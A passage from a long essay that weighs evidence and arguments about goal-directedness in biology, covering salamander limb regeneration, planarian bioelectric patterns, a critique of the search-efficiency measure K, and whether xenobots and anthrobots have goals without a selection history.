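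Several groups found the beta-catenin effect independently within months, whereas most of the work on voltage and planarian heads comes from Levin's laboratory and its collaborators. Other laboratories could help by repeating the experiment on normal-looking worms, ideally with scorers who don't know which worms had been in octanol.

### What a salamander's leg remembers

The main alternative to a stored target for the salamander's leg is positional information, a theory that the biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed in 1969. Each cell has a value, like an address, that depends on its position and guides how it develops. The cell might get this value from the concentration of a signal that fades with distance from its source. After a cut through the wrist, the cells at the stump have wrist addresses, and new cells fill in the addresses beyond. Growth slows when there are no more gaps between the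 addresses of neighbouring cells. No cell needs a record of the whole leg, because each only has to keep its own address and compare it with its neighbours'.

Grafts can test whether regenerating tissue follows a local rule or a target for the whole leg. Grafting the growing tip of a left leg onto the stump of a right leg puts cells from the front of the limb beside cells from the back, and the animal often grows extra feet where they meet. In 1976 Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant showed that a rule for filling gaps between mismatched neighbouring cells could account for the extra limbs and where they appear. If the tissue had been comparing the leg with a stored target that had one foot, it should not have grown the extra feet.

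Biologists have also removed a salamander's hand, buried the end of the arm in its side, and let it heal there. They then cut through the upper arm. The outer part of the arm, which now gets its blood from the body wall, has a fresh wound facing the shoulder. From this wound, it grows a second elbow and forearm, and a hand. This contradicts the prediction that an animal doesn't regrow parts it already has, but is expected if cells at a cut always fill in the addresses farther out along the limb.

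In these grafts, a stored target for the leg and a set of local rules predict different results, and the local rules predict the outcome more accurately. Levin could say that such drastic surgery scrambles the stored record, as it might scramble a computer's memory. But that wouldn't explain why the extra parts grow where the gap-filling rule predicts.

In 2025 Leo Otte, Elly Tanaka and colleagues reported that cells in the legs of axolotls, a kind of salamander, store a record of which side of the leg they are on. Cells on the little-finger side keep a gene called Hand2 slightly active throughout life. After an amputation, this enables them to release a signal called Shh, which helps to organise the new limb and makes Hand2 more active. When the leg has regrown, the cells stop making Shh but keep Hand2 on. When the researchers exposed cells from the thumb side to Shh during regrowth, those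 cells switched on Hand2, kept it on, and could make Shh after a later amputation.

A regenerating leg contains a lasting record that a brief signal can rewrite, as Levin's account requires. The record seems to work as a switch, and it specifies which side of the limb a cell belongs to. The leg takes shape when cells with different records signal to one another and grow.

### Do cells read the voltage pattern?

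Levin goes further with planarians and claims that a pattern of voltages across many cells represents the future body. There is good evidence that electricity affects the body's layout. In the 1940s and 1950s, Gordon Marsh and Harold Beams used applied currents to control the head-to-tail axis of regenerating pieces, according to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that treatments that reduce the voltage across cell membranes can produce worms with two heads, and that a drug that increases it can produce worms with none. Durant and colleagues used the same drug to return two-headed worms to normal. In both cases the drug led to one fewer head, as one would expect if voltage influences whether a wound makes a head.

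Voltage can influence regeneration without being a message that cells read. Drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine signalling can also produce both headless and two-headed planarians, according to the same review. Silencing beta-catenin produces two heads as well. Voltage may be one of several influences on a single switch. If so, there is no more reason to say that voltage represents the body than to say that dopamine does.

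One way to test whether cells respond to voltage itself is to change it using different ions. If they do, the response should be the same whether potassium, chloride or hydrogen ions carry the charge. If only one ion produces the response, the cells are probably responding to that ion rather than to the voltage.

A more informative test would be to write a new voltage pattern and predict the resulting body. If a patch of reduced voltage specifies where the head forms, moving the patch to the worm's side should move the head there. This is difficult in planarians because, according to Durant and colleagues, biologists have no practical way to add ion channels to their cells. They can do so in frog embryos, where changing the voltage of small groups of cells has produced eyes where they never normally form. That is the strongest evidence that a certain voltage can carry a specific instruction.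 But as with the frogs' legs, the voltage triggers the formation of an eye without specifying the lens and retina. To show that a pattern represents a whole body, someone would have to combine several such instructions and get the corresponding arrangement of organs.

An experimenter could also put voltage and Wnt signalling in conflict by giving a rear wound the voltage typical of a head while silencing the gene that restrains Wnt, so that Wnt signalling stays high. If the worm grows a head, voltage can act without lowering Wnt. If it grows a tail, voltage probably works through Wnt. In that case, voltage could still carry information about what to grow, since information can pass through several steps, but it would not be the final signal determining what the cells grow.

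The normal-looking worms raise another problem for the idea of a target. If the altered voltage pattern worked like a thermostat's setpoint, these worms' bodies would have differed from their target for weeks, and the worms would have started to change shape. None did until someone cut it. Levin could reply that only a wound starts the comparison between body and target, much as a thermostat keeps its setting while the heating is off. But planarians constantly replace their cells, and *Girardia* remodelled its altered heads without a new wound, so intact planarians can change their shape.

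A simpler explanation is that the voltage pattern affects the choice between head and tail soon after a cut and otherwise does little. Changing the pattern at different times after the cut would test this. If cells keep comparing the body with the pattern, a change at any time should redirect growth, even in an intact worm. If the pattern only influences an early choice, changes made after some point should have no effect. The experiment with ten worms suggests that any such point comes more than two days after the cut.

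## Measuring competence by search efficiency

A planarian placed in barium loses its head, then grows a new one that tolerates barium. Biologists can agree that the animal has solved a problem and still disagree about whether to call this cognition. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose measuring search efficiency, or K, instead of debating the word. K compares the effort a system spends on reaching an end with the effort a blind search for the same end would take. They estimate that a crawling amoeba does about two hundred times better than blind search, and the planarian about 10^21 times better.

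### The problem space

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described human problem-solving as a search through possible states, such as positions in chess. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend this description to cells and tissues. Their "problem space" has five parts:

1. The states (S) are the conditions the system could be in that matter to the problem. Some of them are starting states and some are goal states.
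2. The operators (O) are the elementary moves from one state to another, each with a cost.
3. The constraints (C) list the moves that are physically impossible in each state.
4. The evaluation (E) scores how good each state is for the system.
5. The horizon (H) is the number of moves that the system looks ahead.

For someone in a maze, the states are the squares, the operators are steps, and the constraints are the walls. The evaluation might be nearness to the exit, and the horizon is how many steps ahead the person plans. Search efficiency is then

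K = log10(blind cost / agent cost)

K compares the average number of steps, or the average time or energy, that a system needs for a search with what a walker choosing at random among the permitted moves would need. Both averages are taken over many attempts. A system that does only as well as the random walker has a K of 0, and each additional unit of K means a tenfold reduction in the steps, time or energy needed.

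Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the horizon, or how many moves ahead an organism looks, at about one for the amoeba and 22,000 for the planarian. They get the second figure by dividing six hours, the length of one phase in the life of the worm's stem cells, by a time step of one second. But a process can take six hours without anything in it looking six hours ahead, and the same calculation would give a candle that burns for six hours a horizon of about 22,000 moves. This problem doesn't affect the formula, which doesn't include the horizon.

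### A walker on a line

Suppose a walker starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 100. A wall at 0 always sends it back to 1, and everywhere else it steps left or right with equal probability. Let T(n) be the average number of steps it still needs from position n. Each step costs 1 and leaves the walker on one side or the other, so

T(n) = 1 + [T(n − 1) + T(n + 1)]/2

The boundary conditions are T(100) = 0 and T(0) = 1 + T(1). The solution is T(n) = 100² − n², which gives 10,000 steps from position 0. A walker that always steps right needs 100 steps, so its K is log10(10,000/100) = 2. A walker that steps right 52% of the time, roughly the bias of Lee and McShea's bacteria in their channel, needs about 2,200 steps and has a K of 0.7.

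Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K automatically allows for the difficulty of a task, because both the blind and the directed search take longer in a larger space. On the line, however, the blind search lengthens faster. If the target is at 1,000, the blind walker needs a million steps and the perfect walker needs 1,000, so K rises to 3. The weakly biased walker scores 1.6 on this longer line, which is more than the perfect walker scores on a line of length 10.

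K also depends partly on the room, because the position of the wall affects how long the blind walker takes. If the wall stands 900 steps behind the starting point, the directed walker still needs 100 steps to reach position 100, but the blind one often wanders backwards and needs 190,000 on average. K is now 3.3, although the directed walker has done nothing different. With no wall, the blind walker's average is infinite.

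K is also supposed to add up over independent stages of a task. It does when the reductions in search multiply, as with a combination lock whose dials must all be right at once. But two walks in a row take 20,000 blind steps or 200 directed ones, so their combined K is still 2, not 4.

### An amoeba in a gradient

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawls by pushing out bulges called pseudopods, and moves towards higher concentrations of the chemical cyclic AMP. *Navigation of Chemotactic Cells by Parallel Signaling to Pseudopod Persistence and Orientation* (Bosgraaf and Van Haastert, 2009) found that a shallow gradient only slightly biases the direction pseudopods grow in. The cell tends to split existing pseudopods alternately to the left and right, which keeps it moving roughly straight and amplifies the bias up to fivefold.

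Chis-Ciure and Levin describe this cell's problem space in detail. The states are about 500 patches of its surface, the operators are pseudopods about 3 µm long that appear every 15 seconds or so, and the constraints include the tension at which the membrane would tear. But their calculation of K uses only the distance to the goal, 100 µm, and the times that a blind search and a guided search would take. For the blind search, they divide the square of the distance by the cell's random motility, a measure of how fast it wanders from its starting point when nothing guides it. They take the motility to be 30 to 40 µm² per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They assume that the guided cell arrives in 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

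A cell that covers 100 µm in 100 seconds is moving at 60 µm per minute. *A Cytohesin Homolog in Dictyostelium Amoebae* reports about 10 µm per minute for normal cells crawling towards cyclic AMP, so the trip should take at least ten minutes. This lowers K to about 1.5. The motility figures come from *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum*, in which Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues (2021) measured about 19 µm² per minute in normal air and 40 in air with almost no oxygen. Using the value for normal air makes the blind search longer and raises K to 1.7. Chis-Ciure and Levin also point out that another standard formula, the one that fits the walker on the line, would halve the blind time. Depending on these choices, the amoeba does roughly 12 to 50 times better than a blind search, well short of two hundred times.

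The blind baseline is harder to define for an amoeba. According to *Food Searching Strategy of Amoeboid Cells by Starvation Induced Run Length Extension*, cells starved for one hour spread over about 1,500 µm² in 15 minutes, while cells starved for five hours spread over about 20,000 µm². Both crawl at the same speed, but the hungrier cells turn less and rarely cross their own tracks. If the blind search takes proportionally less time, K for the same guided trip falls by about 1.1, even though the cell has become better at exploring.

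Always using the most random walk possible as the baseline, as the definition of K requires, would avoid this, but a forager could then score above 0 with no information about where its food is. In a model by Campeau, Simons and Stevens (2024), foragers that could evolve any pattern of random moves always evolved a mixture of frequent local moves and rare long ones, which consistently beat another well-known kind of random search.

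A biologist also has to name the goal before calculating K, and can't use K to tell whether that goal is wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the amoeba as heading for a patch of nutrients. In *Dictyostelium*, though, cyclic AMP is the signal that starving cells release and follow when they gather into a many-celled body. K is the same whether the cell is seeking food, other cells or cyclic AMP itself.

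### Ten genes in barium

The planarian's score is far higher because its blind search is through combinations of gene transcripts. About 2,700 transcripts differed in activity between the worm's old heads and the barium-tolerant ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of them together, and there are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten from 2,700. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try a new combination every 30 hours, so trying every combination once would take about 1.9 × 10^20 years. The worms had new heads by day 37, which gives a K of about 21.

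They regard this as a deliberately low estimate, since many more genes might be involved. But nobody measured the number ten. Repeating their calculation with other numbers shows how much depends on it:

| Genes that must change together | Time for the blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 110 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10^42 years | 44 |

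The worms do the same thing in every row. Some evidence also supports the upper rows. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that drugs that block calcium or chloride channels prevent barium from destroying the head, and that blocking a channel called TRPM removes the tolerance worms have acquired. However, a drug can affect the products of several genes, and saving a head is easier than regrowing one. Even so, it seems that a few changes may have a large effect.

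The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. Crab neurons can produce nearly the same electrical activity with quite different mixtures of ion channels, and the same may be true of planarian cells. If a million combinations give tolerance, K falls by 6.

Most important, a partly correct set of changes counts for nothing in the blind search. Suppose instead that each of the ten changes helps a little by itself. In one round, 100,000 cells could try changing each of the 2,700 genes about 37 times. If all the cells then adopted the most helpful change and started again, they would have all ten after ten rounds, or twelve and a half days. This search still tries genes at random and differs only in keeping the changes that help. The worms took three times as long, so K measured against this baseline would be about −0.5.

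Cells may not need to try combinations of genes. When a cell overheats, a single regulator switches on many protective genes at once. If a disturbed voltage or calcium level also switches on many genes together in cells exposed to barium, treating those genes as independent choices overstates how hard the search is.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this kind of risk. They write that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. An unfairly handicapped null model would exaggerate intelligence, so they require the blind search to face the same constraints and costs as the real system. Their planarian calculation doesn't meet this requirement. They list the worm's Wnt gradients and gap junctions among its constraints, but the blind search picks any ten genes as if the worm had neither.

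### Corks, proteins and salt

A cork that a stream carries from position 0 to position 100, one place at a time, has a K of 2, the same as the directed walker. Like the ball in a bowl, the cork reaches its end state reliably without pursuing it. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that the current is part of the problem space, so the blind walker must drift with it too. That seems right, and it lowers the cork's K to 0.

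The same answer doesn't work for a protein, because there the forces are inside the system. In the late 1960s the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its folded shape by trying every possible shape. A chain of 100 links, each with three possible positions, has about 5 × 10^47 shapes, and trying ten trillion of them a second would take about 10^27 years. Real proteins often fold in a second or less, which would give a K of about 35, far above the planarian's. They fold this fast because a partly folded chain is usually more stable than an unfolded one, so each correct contact tends to last while others form. Levinthal's paradox is a warning against treating movement down a slope as a blind search, and that may well be a mistake in the planarian calculation.

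A high score does not require natural selection. Proteins' scores may reflect an evolved competence, since selection favoured those that fold well, but salt did not evolve. Fifty sodium ions and fifty chloride ions can fill a hundred places in about 10^29 ways, and only two of these alternate perfectly. A small crystal that adds its ions in the right order would still have a K of about 29.

*Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) made a similar point about an earlier comparison with blind search, by the intelligent-design proponents William Dembski, Winston Ewert and Robert Marks. It explains that a simple rule that moves to a neighbouring genotype whenever it is fitter does far better than picking genotypes at random. A large advantage over blind search may therefore show only that there was a slope and that something went up it.

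Chis-Ciure and Levin expect the objection that organisms obviously beat blind search. They answer that K makes this claim measurable and therefore refutable. This is a fair answer within one problem space, where one could, for instance, compare normal and mutant amoebae in the same gradient. But even there, K combines different abilities. The cytohesin mutants steer as well as normal cells but crawl at 8 µm per minute instead of 10, so with a shared baseline they would score 0.1 lower because they are slower.

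Putting amoebae, planarians and the vertebrate cortex on one scale is much less plausible. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves ask whether a blind search by a patch of cortex should range over synaptic strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. They say each choice shifts K by a constant, which can be many orders of magnitude. The shift doesn't affect a comparison between two strategies in the same space, but it can determine the result when one compares an amoeba with a worm.

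### A harder baseline

K measures departure from randomness. Goal pursuit can cause this, but so can currents, chemical bonds and crystal lattices. Chis-Ciure and Levin start from William James's definition of intelligence as reaching a fixed end by varying means, but K doesn't measure whether the means vary, and the directed walker has only one means.

Other recent measures don't use chance as the baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test for AI systems, compares the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment with the number people need. Enlarging the search space then makes the task longer for both. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance to avoid making humans the standard for everything else, and people can't provide a baseline for tasks such as regrowing a head. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns irreversible information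 processing into goal-directed physical work. This may exclude the cork, which does no obvious information processing, but someone still has to decide which work is goal-directed.

A more useful baseline for cells would be a particle subject to the same force. Amselem, Theves and colleagues (2012), in *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis*, tracked many amoebae in steady gradients of cyclic AMP and fitted their movements with an equation that combines friction, random noise and a force along the gradient. Simulated particles that obeyed the equation matched the speeds and directions of the whole population, though they varied less than individual cells did. Amselem and colleagues call the model purely descriptive, and the "force" stands for the work of receptors and pseudopods. But in an open gradient the particle would have nearly the same K as the amoeba.

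An experimenter could therefore fit the particle to the cell's movement in the open, then put both in a maze with dead ends. The score would be the logarithm of the ratio of the particle's average arrival time to the cell's. A particle stuck in a dead end never arrives, which would make its average infinite, so the experimenter should set a time limit and count it as the arrival time for failed runs. A cork would score 0 because the fitted particle does everything the cork does. A folding protein would also score 0 if the model included its internal forces and the jostling of the water around it.

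The amoeba might well do better than a particle fitted to a fixed gradient. Cochet-Escartin and colleagues mention that cells can find their way through mazes by using up an attractant and following the resulting gradient, since a dead end soon runs out of attractant while an open passage keeps supplying more. In their own experiments, amoebae under a glass coverslip used up the oxygen around them, then moved outwards in a ring for many hours towards places that still had oxygen. The particle cannot create a gradient in this way, and would stay where the fixed one had left it.

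Once biologists knew how the cells did it, they could add the consumption of attractant to the particle's equation, and the score would fall back towards 0. The score would measure how far a system outperforms one specified mechanism. It is more modest than K, but it can't become enormous just because the space is large, and anyone who reports it has to name the mechanism that the cell outperformed.

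## Xenobots, anthrobots and goals without a selection history

If all goals come from natural selection, we can work out an amoeba's goals by asking what helped its ancestors to survive and reproduce. Xenobots have no such ancestors. They are clumps of living cells, less than a millimetre across, that move around a dish by themselves. Researchers make them from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Levin and his colleagues have also made "anthrobots" from human cells. On the selection view, it is unclear what goals such bodies could have, or whether they have any. To judge whether they are counterexamples to that view, we need to know how much of their behaviour people designed, how much the cells inherited, and whether anything new in it is directed at a goal.

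### Walkers designed by a computer

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design xenobots that walk. The simulated bodies were made of small blocks, some passive like skin and others contracting twice a second like heart muscle. The algorithm scored random bodies by how far they travelled in ten seconds, deleted the slow ones and replaced them with altered copies of the faster ones. The researchers ran the algorithm 100 times from different starting populations. They then rejected designs that stopped working when the timing of the contractions varied or that would be too hard to build.

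To build a xenobot, the researchers let stem cells from frog embryos stick together, then carved the lump with forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. Where the design required muscle, they added cells that develop into heart muscle. They suppressed the cilia that a frog embryo's skin normally grows, because the beating of the cilia would also have moved the body. The researchers built six xenobots to one design, and in 27 ten-minute trials the xenobots moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. Both the xenobots and the simulated version moved a much shorter distance when upside down.

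Kriegman and colleagues turned the xenobots over to check that the designed shape produced the movement, and the test worked well for that purpose. It is also the closest that the experiment comes to a perturbation test of goal-directedness. Xenobots that were trying to get somewhere might have righted themselves or found another way to push, but these just travelled less far. The result isn't decisive, because an upturned tortoise may also get nowhere while trying hard.

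The researchers set the aim of travelling far, much as a householder sets a thermostat. These xenobots are also a poor example of bodies without a selection history, because the algorithm selected their shape for movement, although it did so in a computer. The researchers did not plan the heart cells' synchronized contractions, which helped the xenobots walk, but heart cells contract together in every frog.

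### Swimmers that nobody carved

In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (2021), Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported a simpler kind of xenobot that has no muscle and swims with its cilia. To make one, a researcher cuts a patch of future skin, called the animal cap, from a day-old frog embryo and leaves it in mildly salty water. The patch closes up within an hour or so, and after about four days it is a ball covered in beating cilia. The balls are roughly half a millimetre across, usually swim in a helix, and live for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the egg.

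Developmental biologists have studied animal caps for decades, so critics have asked whether xenobots are anything new. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston grants that the simplest xenobots are animal caps, but replies that the criticism overlooks the variety of the other designs. The simplest xenobots are the most useful for the dispute about goals, because nobody chose their shape or how they would move. Their cells inherited the tendency to stick together and to grow cilia. The cilia drive water over the skin of an embryo, and the same beating drives a small, free ball of cells through the water.

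The swimming is new, then, but nothing suggests that it is directed at a goal. The helical path doesn't lead to any particular place, and experimenters can't test for a goal by blocking the route until someone proposes a destination.

Healing is a better candidate for a goal. Kriegman and colleagues found in 2020 that xenobots close cuts in their surface. A cut is a disturbance, and closing it is persistence in the sense used earlier. But embryonic skin also has to close wounds, so if an intact surface is a goal, selection favoured it long before xenobots existed.

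### Copies made by collision

Xenobots can make more xenobots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put twelve swimming xenobots, each of about 3,000 cells, into a dish with some 60,000 loose frog stem cells. Over 20 hours, the xenobots pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and, over five days, grew cilia and began to swim. The researchers then moved these offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells, where they could build piles of their own.

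The process stopped after one generation of offspring in four of five trials and after two in the fifth. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers. In dishes without parents, no offspring formed at any density of loose cells, so the swimmers caused the piles.

Kriegman and colleagues next used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a parent shape that would keep replication going longer. It found a C shape, which catches loose cells in its opening and pushes them along. In three trials with C-shaped parents, replication lasted two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut short the trial that lasted two.

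Levin and Resnik use this as an example of a new way to reach a goal, saying that xenobots replicate this way "when the normal frog mode of reproduction is not available to them". There are several reasons to doubt this claim, but if it were right, xenobots would meet William James's criterion of varying means.

Xenobots also pile up inert particles, which cannot become offspring. Kriegman and colleagues describe this piling as a side effect of movement, and the xenobots seem to do the same thing when the particles are living cells.

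The simulated swimmers had no programmed goal. They sensed nothing, and their cilia pushed in random directions, yet some swarms built piles large enough to count as offspring. So we don't need to suppose that xenobots are trying to reproduce when they build such piles.

Finally, the C-shaped parents had round offspring, so if their goal was to copy themselves, they failed every time. The offspring are round because surface tension rounds off a clump of loose frog cells, whatever the shape of the body that pushed them together. Kriegman and colleagues also say they can't identify anything in xenobots that corresponds to the blueprint or the controller in classic designs for self-replicating machines.

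The comparison with empty dishes shows that the xenobots make the piles, but not that they would change their behavior if something stopped a pile from growing. To find out, an experimenter could break up each pile when it reached 40 cells and see whether the xenobots gathered those cells again. The experimenter could also drive small plastic balls along paths recorded from xenobots in undisturbed dishes, as a baseline like the particle suggested for the amoeba. If the xenobots rebuilt the piles much more often than the balls did, that would be evidence that they aim to make piles. Another test would be to put living cells in one half of the dish and inert beads in the other, and see whether the xenobots spent more time among the cells. Levin and Resnik themselves ask for tests of this kind.

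*Wetware network-based AI* (2026) is less careful, crediting xenobots with agency, persistence, goal-orientation and even memory of their environment. Xenobots walk, swim and make piles, but this behaviour is not enough to establish any of those properties.

### Human cells on a scratched sheet

Frog embryos are unusually good at reorganising themselves, so it was unclear whether adult human cells could do anything similar. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, showed that they could. Each anthrobot starts as one cell from the lining of an adult's airway. In a gel, the cell divides for two weeks and forms a hollow ball with cilia on the inside. The researchers then dissolve the gel and move the ball to liquid in a dish it can't stick to. Within about a week, the cilia are on the outside and many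 of the balls can swim.

Anthrobots are between 30 and 500 micrometres across, swim at 5 to 50 micrometres a second and live for 45 to 60 days. About half of the 2,281 that Gumuskaya and colleagues examined never moved, although most of those had cilia. In the body, cilia carry mucus and trapped particles out of the airways. Other laboratories had already grown airway cells into small balls, according to the Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells*. Gumuskaya's team designed conditions that bring the cilia to the outside. The biologist Jamie Davies told Scientific American that swimming is almost inevitable once beating cilia are free of the gel.

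Gumuskaya and colleagues divided films of anthrobots into 30-second periods and classified the movement in each. An anthrobot that swam in a circle had a 92 per cent chance of circling in the next period too. They call this "persistence", but it is not the kind that involves returning to a course after a disturbance. A boat with oars on only one side also keeps going in circles. The arrangement of the cilia seems to explain the anthrobots' paths in much the same way. Most that circled had cilia gathered on one part of the surface, whereas most that swam straight had cilia all over. A drug that stops cilia from beating greatly reduced the movement. *AggreBots* (2025) gives a similar account of how these bodies move and describes building them from joined pieces of tissue, whose choice and arrangement can determine the movement.

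The result that attracted most attention involved damaged nerve tissue. The researchers grew a flat sheet of human neurons and scraped a gap in it. Single anthrobots travelled along the gap, and those that turned a moderate amount followed its edges best. The researchers also crowded anthrobots together until they fused into larger "superbots", and laid ten of these across gaps. Five stayed attached to both sides for three days. Under all five, neurons filled the gap about as densely as in the undamaged sheet, while the rest of the gap stayed much emptier. A piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, did not have this effect.

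The researchers chose where to put the superbots, and the neurons did the growing, so the result doesn't show that the superbots set out to repair the wound. The agarose rules out simple pressure as the explanation, but it differs from a superbot in many other ways. The superbots might release a substance that neurons respond to, or provide a surface that neurons can grow along. They might also carry traces of retinoic acid, which the researchers used to grow them and which can encourage nerve cells to develop. Gumuskaya and colleagues say they don't yet know which property of the anthrobots matters.

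The researchers could help identify the cause by testing bridges made of dead anthrobots, or of living human tissue without cilia. To test for a goal, they could put superbots a short distance from a gap and see whether the superbots moved to it, or pull a bridge loose from one side and see whether it reattached. They could also compare how well single anthrobots follow a gap in living tissue and a plastic channel of the same shape. If the anthrobots followed both equally well, their route along the gap would show only how a turning body moves when it touches an edge.

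### Genes, sound and neurons

In 2025 Vaibhav Pai and colleagues compared gene activity in self-assembled xenobots with that in frog embryos of the same age. The xenobots had higher levels of at least 537 gene transcripts not typical of skin. Some of the affected genes are involved in sensing sound and touch, so the researchers played sounds to the xenobots and found that they moved differently in response.

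This is a good example of using gene activity to predict behaviour, but reacting to a sound doesn't show that xenobots have a goal. Better evidence would come from testing whether they seek or avoid some level of sound, and whether they find another way there when something blocks them. The comparison was with whole embryos, in which cells get signals from many other tissues, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from living as a xenobot and how much from losing those signals.

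*The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) follows the shape, movement and gene activity of anthrobots over their lives. Such bodies are useful, as the paper proposes, for discovering what cells can do that normal development doesn't reveal. However, moving cells from a body to a dish changes the activity of many genes, and these changes need not serve a goal. The planarians that regrew their heads in barium are more relevant to goals, because their gene activity changed as they solved a definite problem. Nobody seems to have set xenobots or anthrobots a comparable problem.

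Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System* describes "neurobots", similar bodies that contain neurons. These could matter to the dispute because DiFrisco and Gawne allow that an animal with a complex nervous system may represent goals that selection never favoured. A neurobot's nervous system is primitive, but it develops in a body that no ancestor had. If a neurobot learned to reach a certain place in its dish, then took a new route there when the old one was blocked, critics would find it harder to dismiss the goal as a side effect of beating cilia.

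### The argument from missing ancestors

The argument that these bodies refute selection-based accounts runs as follows:

1. If goals come from natural selection, a living thing has only the goals that selection favoured in its ancestors.
2. No ancestor of a xenobot was a xenobot, so selection can't have favoured any goal that belongs to the xenobot as a whole.
3. Xenobots as wholes have goals.
4. Therefore, not all goals come from natural selection.

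Philosophers have argued about an imaginary case of this kind since 1987, when Donald Davidson described lightning that happens to turn a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home and behaves just as he would. Some philosophers who tie purposes to history, notably Ruth Millikan, accept that the copy would have no purposes, at least at first. Most people find this hard to believe, because the copy seems to want things as much as Davidson did. Xenobots are real, but they are a weaker challenge to selection-based accounts, because nothing they do shows as clearly that they want anything.

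The third premise is the weakest. Walking was the researchers' aim, swimming has no known destination, and making piles looks like a side effect. Closing wounds may well be a goal, but then the second premise is doubtful, because selection favoured it in frogs. An intact surface is as useful to a frog as to a xenobot, so the goal isn't specific to the new body.

Defenders of selection can explain the rest by saying that selection shaped the cells, and that their evolved abilities have unusual effects in a dish. Evolved abilities sometimes misfire, as when insects lay their eggs on car bonnets. But xenobot cilia move water just as they do on an embryo, so it is more accurate to say that the researchers have put them to a new use, as when someone opens a tin of paint with a chisel.

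In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin argue that evolution learned more than how to make a frog, since the cells of an ordinary frog can also make a xenobot. On their account, evolution produced cells that other cells can hold in a flat layer of skin, but that build a creature that moves by itself when they are left alone. This supports the selection-based reply at least as much as the argument against it, because it treats the abilities of xenobots as products of evolution. "Learned" may also be too strong. Frog cells can form a xenobot without evolution having learned how to make one, just as a chisel can open a tin without its maker having learned how to open tins.

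Bongard and Levin could answer that these cells, unlike a chisel, arrange themselves. If selection had prepared them only for life in a frog or a human airway, one might expect a detached clump to die or become a disordered mass instead of forming a rounded body that heals and swims. This is the best argument that the cells have some general competence. But known forces explain the rounding, the cells already close wounds and grow cilia in the animal, and about half of the anthrobots never move. To estimate how surprising the successes are, we would also need to know how many other kinds of detached tissue do nothing interesting, and researchers have less reason to publish those results.

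Levin and Resnik's position doesn't depend on this argument. They accept that history can explain where a mechanism came from, but not that it explains how the mechanism works now. Under Moreno and Mossio's organisational approach, a xenobot can also have goals regardless of its ancestry, because healing helps keep its body in existence. It has fewer goals than an animal, since it can't feed itself. Bourrat and Barron's relocation test leads to a similar conclusion. A xenobot survives a move within its dish, but only until its stored energy runs out, and it can reproduce only if someone supplies loose cells.

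### A shape that no ancestor had

A better test of whether goals need a selection history would use the shapes that researchers carve. A clump of frog cells becomes a ball if left alone. Kriegman and colleagues found that a body carved into another shape, such as a C, heals in about an hour and then keeps that shape for the rest of its life. No frog ever had a C-shaped body, so selection can't have favoured that shape in the xenobot's ancestors. But keeping a shape is not enough to make it a goal, since a clay pot also keeps its shape. The test would be to change the C and see whether the xenobot restores it.

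An experimenter could carve some xenobots into a C and others into a cross, let them heal, and then graft extra cells into the mouth of each C and the corners of each cross. Surface tension and wound healing alone should smooth over the graft and leave the body rounder. If the tissue had stored its carved shape, it should move or shed the extra cells until the mouth or corners opened again. The experimenter could also cut off one arm and supply loose cells to replace it. Dyeing the grafted cells would show whether the body moved them or they failed to attach.

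If C-shaped xenobots returned to a C shape and cross-shaped ones to a cross, whether the experimenter had added tissue or removed it, they would be restoring shapes that no ancestor had. That would refute the claim that selection must have favoured each particular goal. If they all became rounder, or sealed their wounds and kept their altered shapes, the inherited abilities of frog cells would be enough to explain the result. The experiments so far give more reason to expect the second outcome, because C-shaped parents produce round offspring and the cells form round bodies without researchers shaping them.

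Even the first outcome would be compatible with a weaker selection-based account. Selection might have favoured a general ability to record the body's present shape and restore it, without favouring any one shape. Similarly, selection favoured the lever-pressing rats' ability to learn, but not their goal of getting food from a lever. Only a system whose parts had never undergone selection could refute this weaker account, and xenobots are made entirely of evolved cells.

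On the weaker account, however, evolved abilities can give rise to goals that selection never favoured, so we cannot infer an individual's goals from its species' history alone. A biologist who accepts this account would have to find out what a xenobot pursues as Levin would, by disturbing it and seeing what it restores.

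## Self-repairing patterns in neural cellular automata

Biologists don't know all the rules that frog cells follow, so they can't easily tell whether a healing xenobot restores a stored shape or just closes a wound. In a computer model, researchers write the rules themselves, so they can check whether local rules are enough for repair. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which a picture of a lizard grows from a single cell and grows back when a user erases part of it. Levin, a co-author, had suggested using neural networks to study regeneration.

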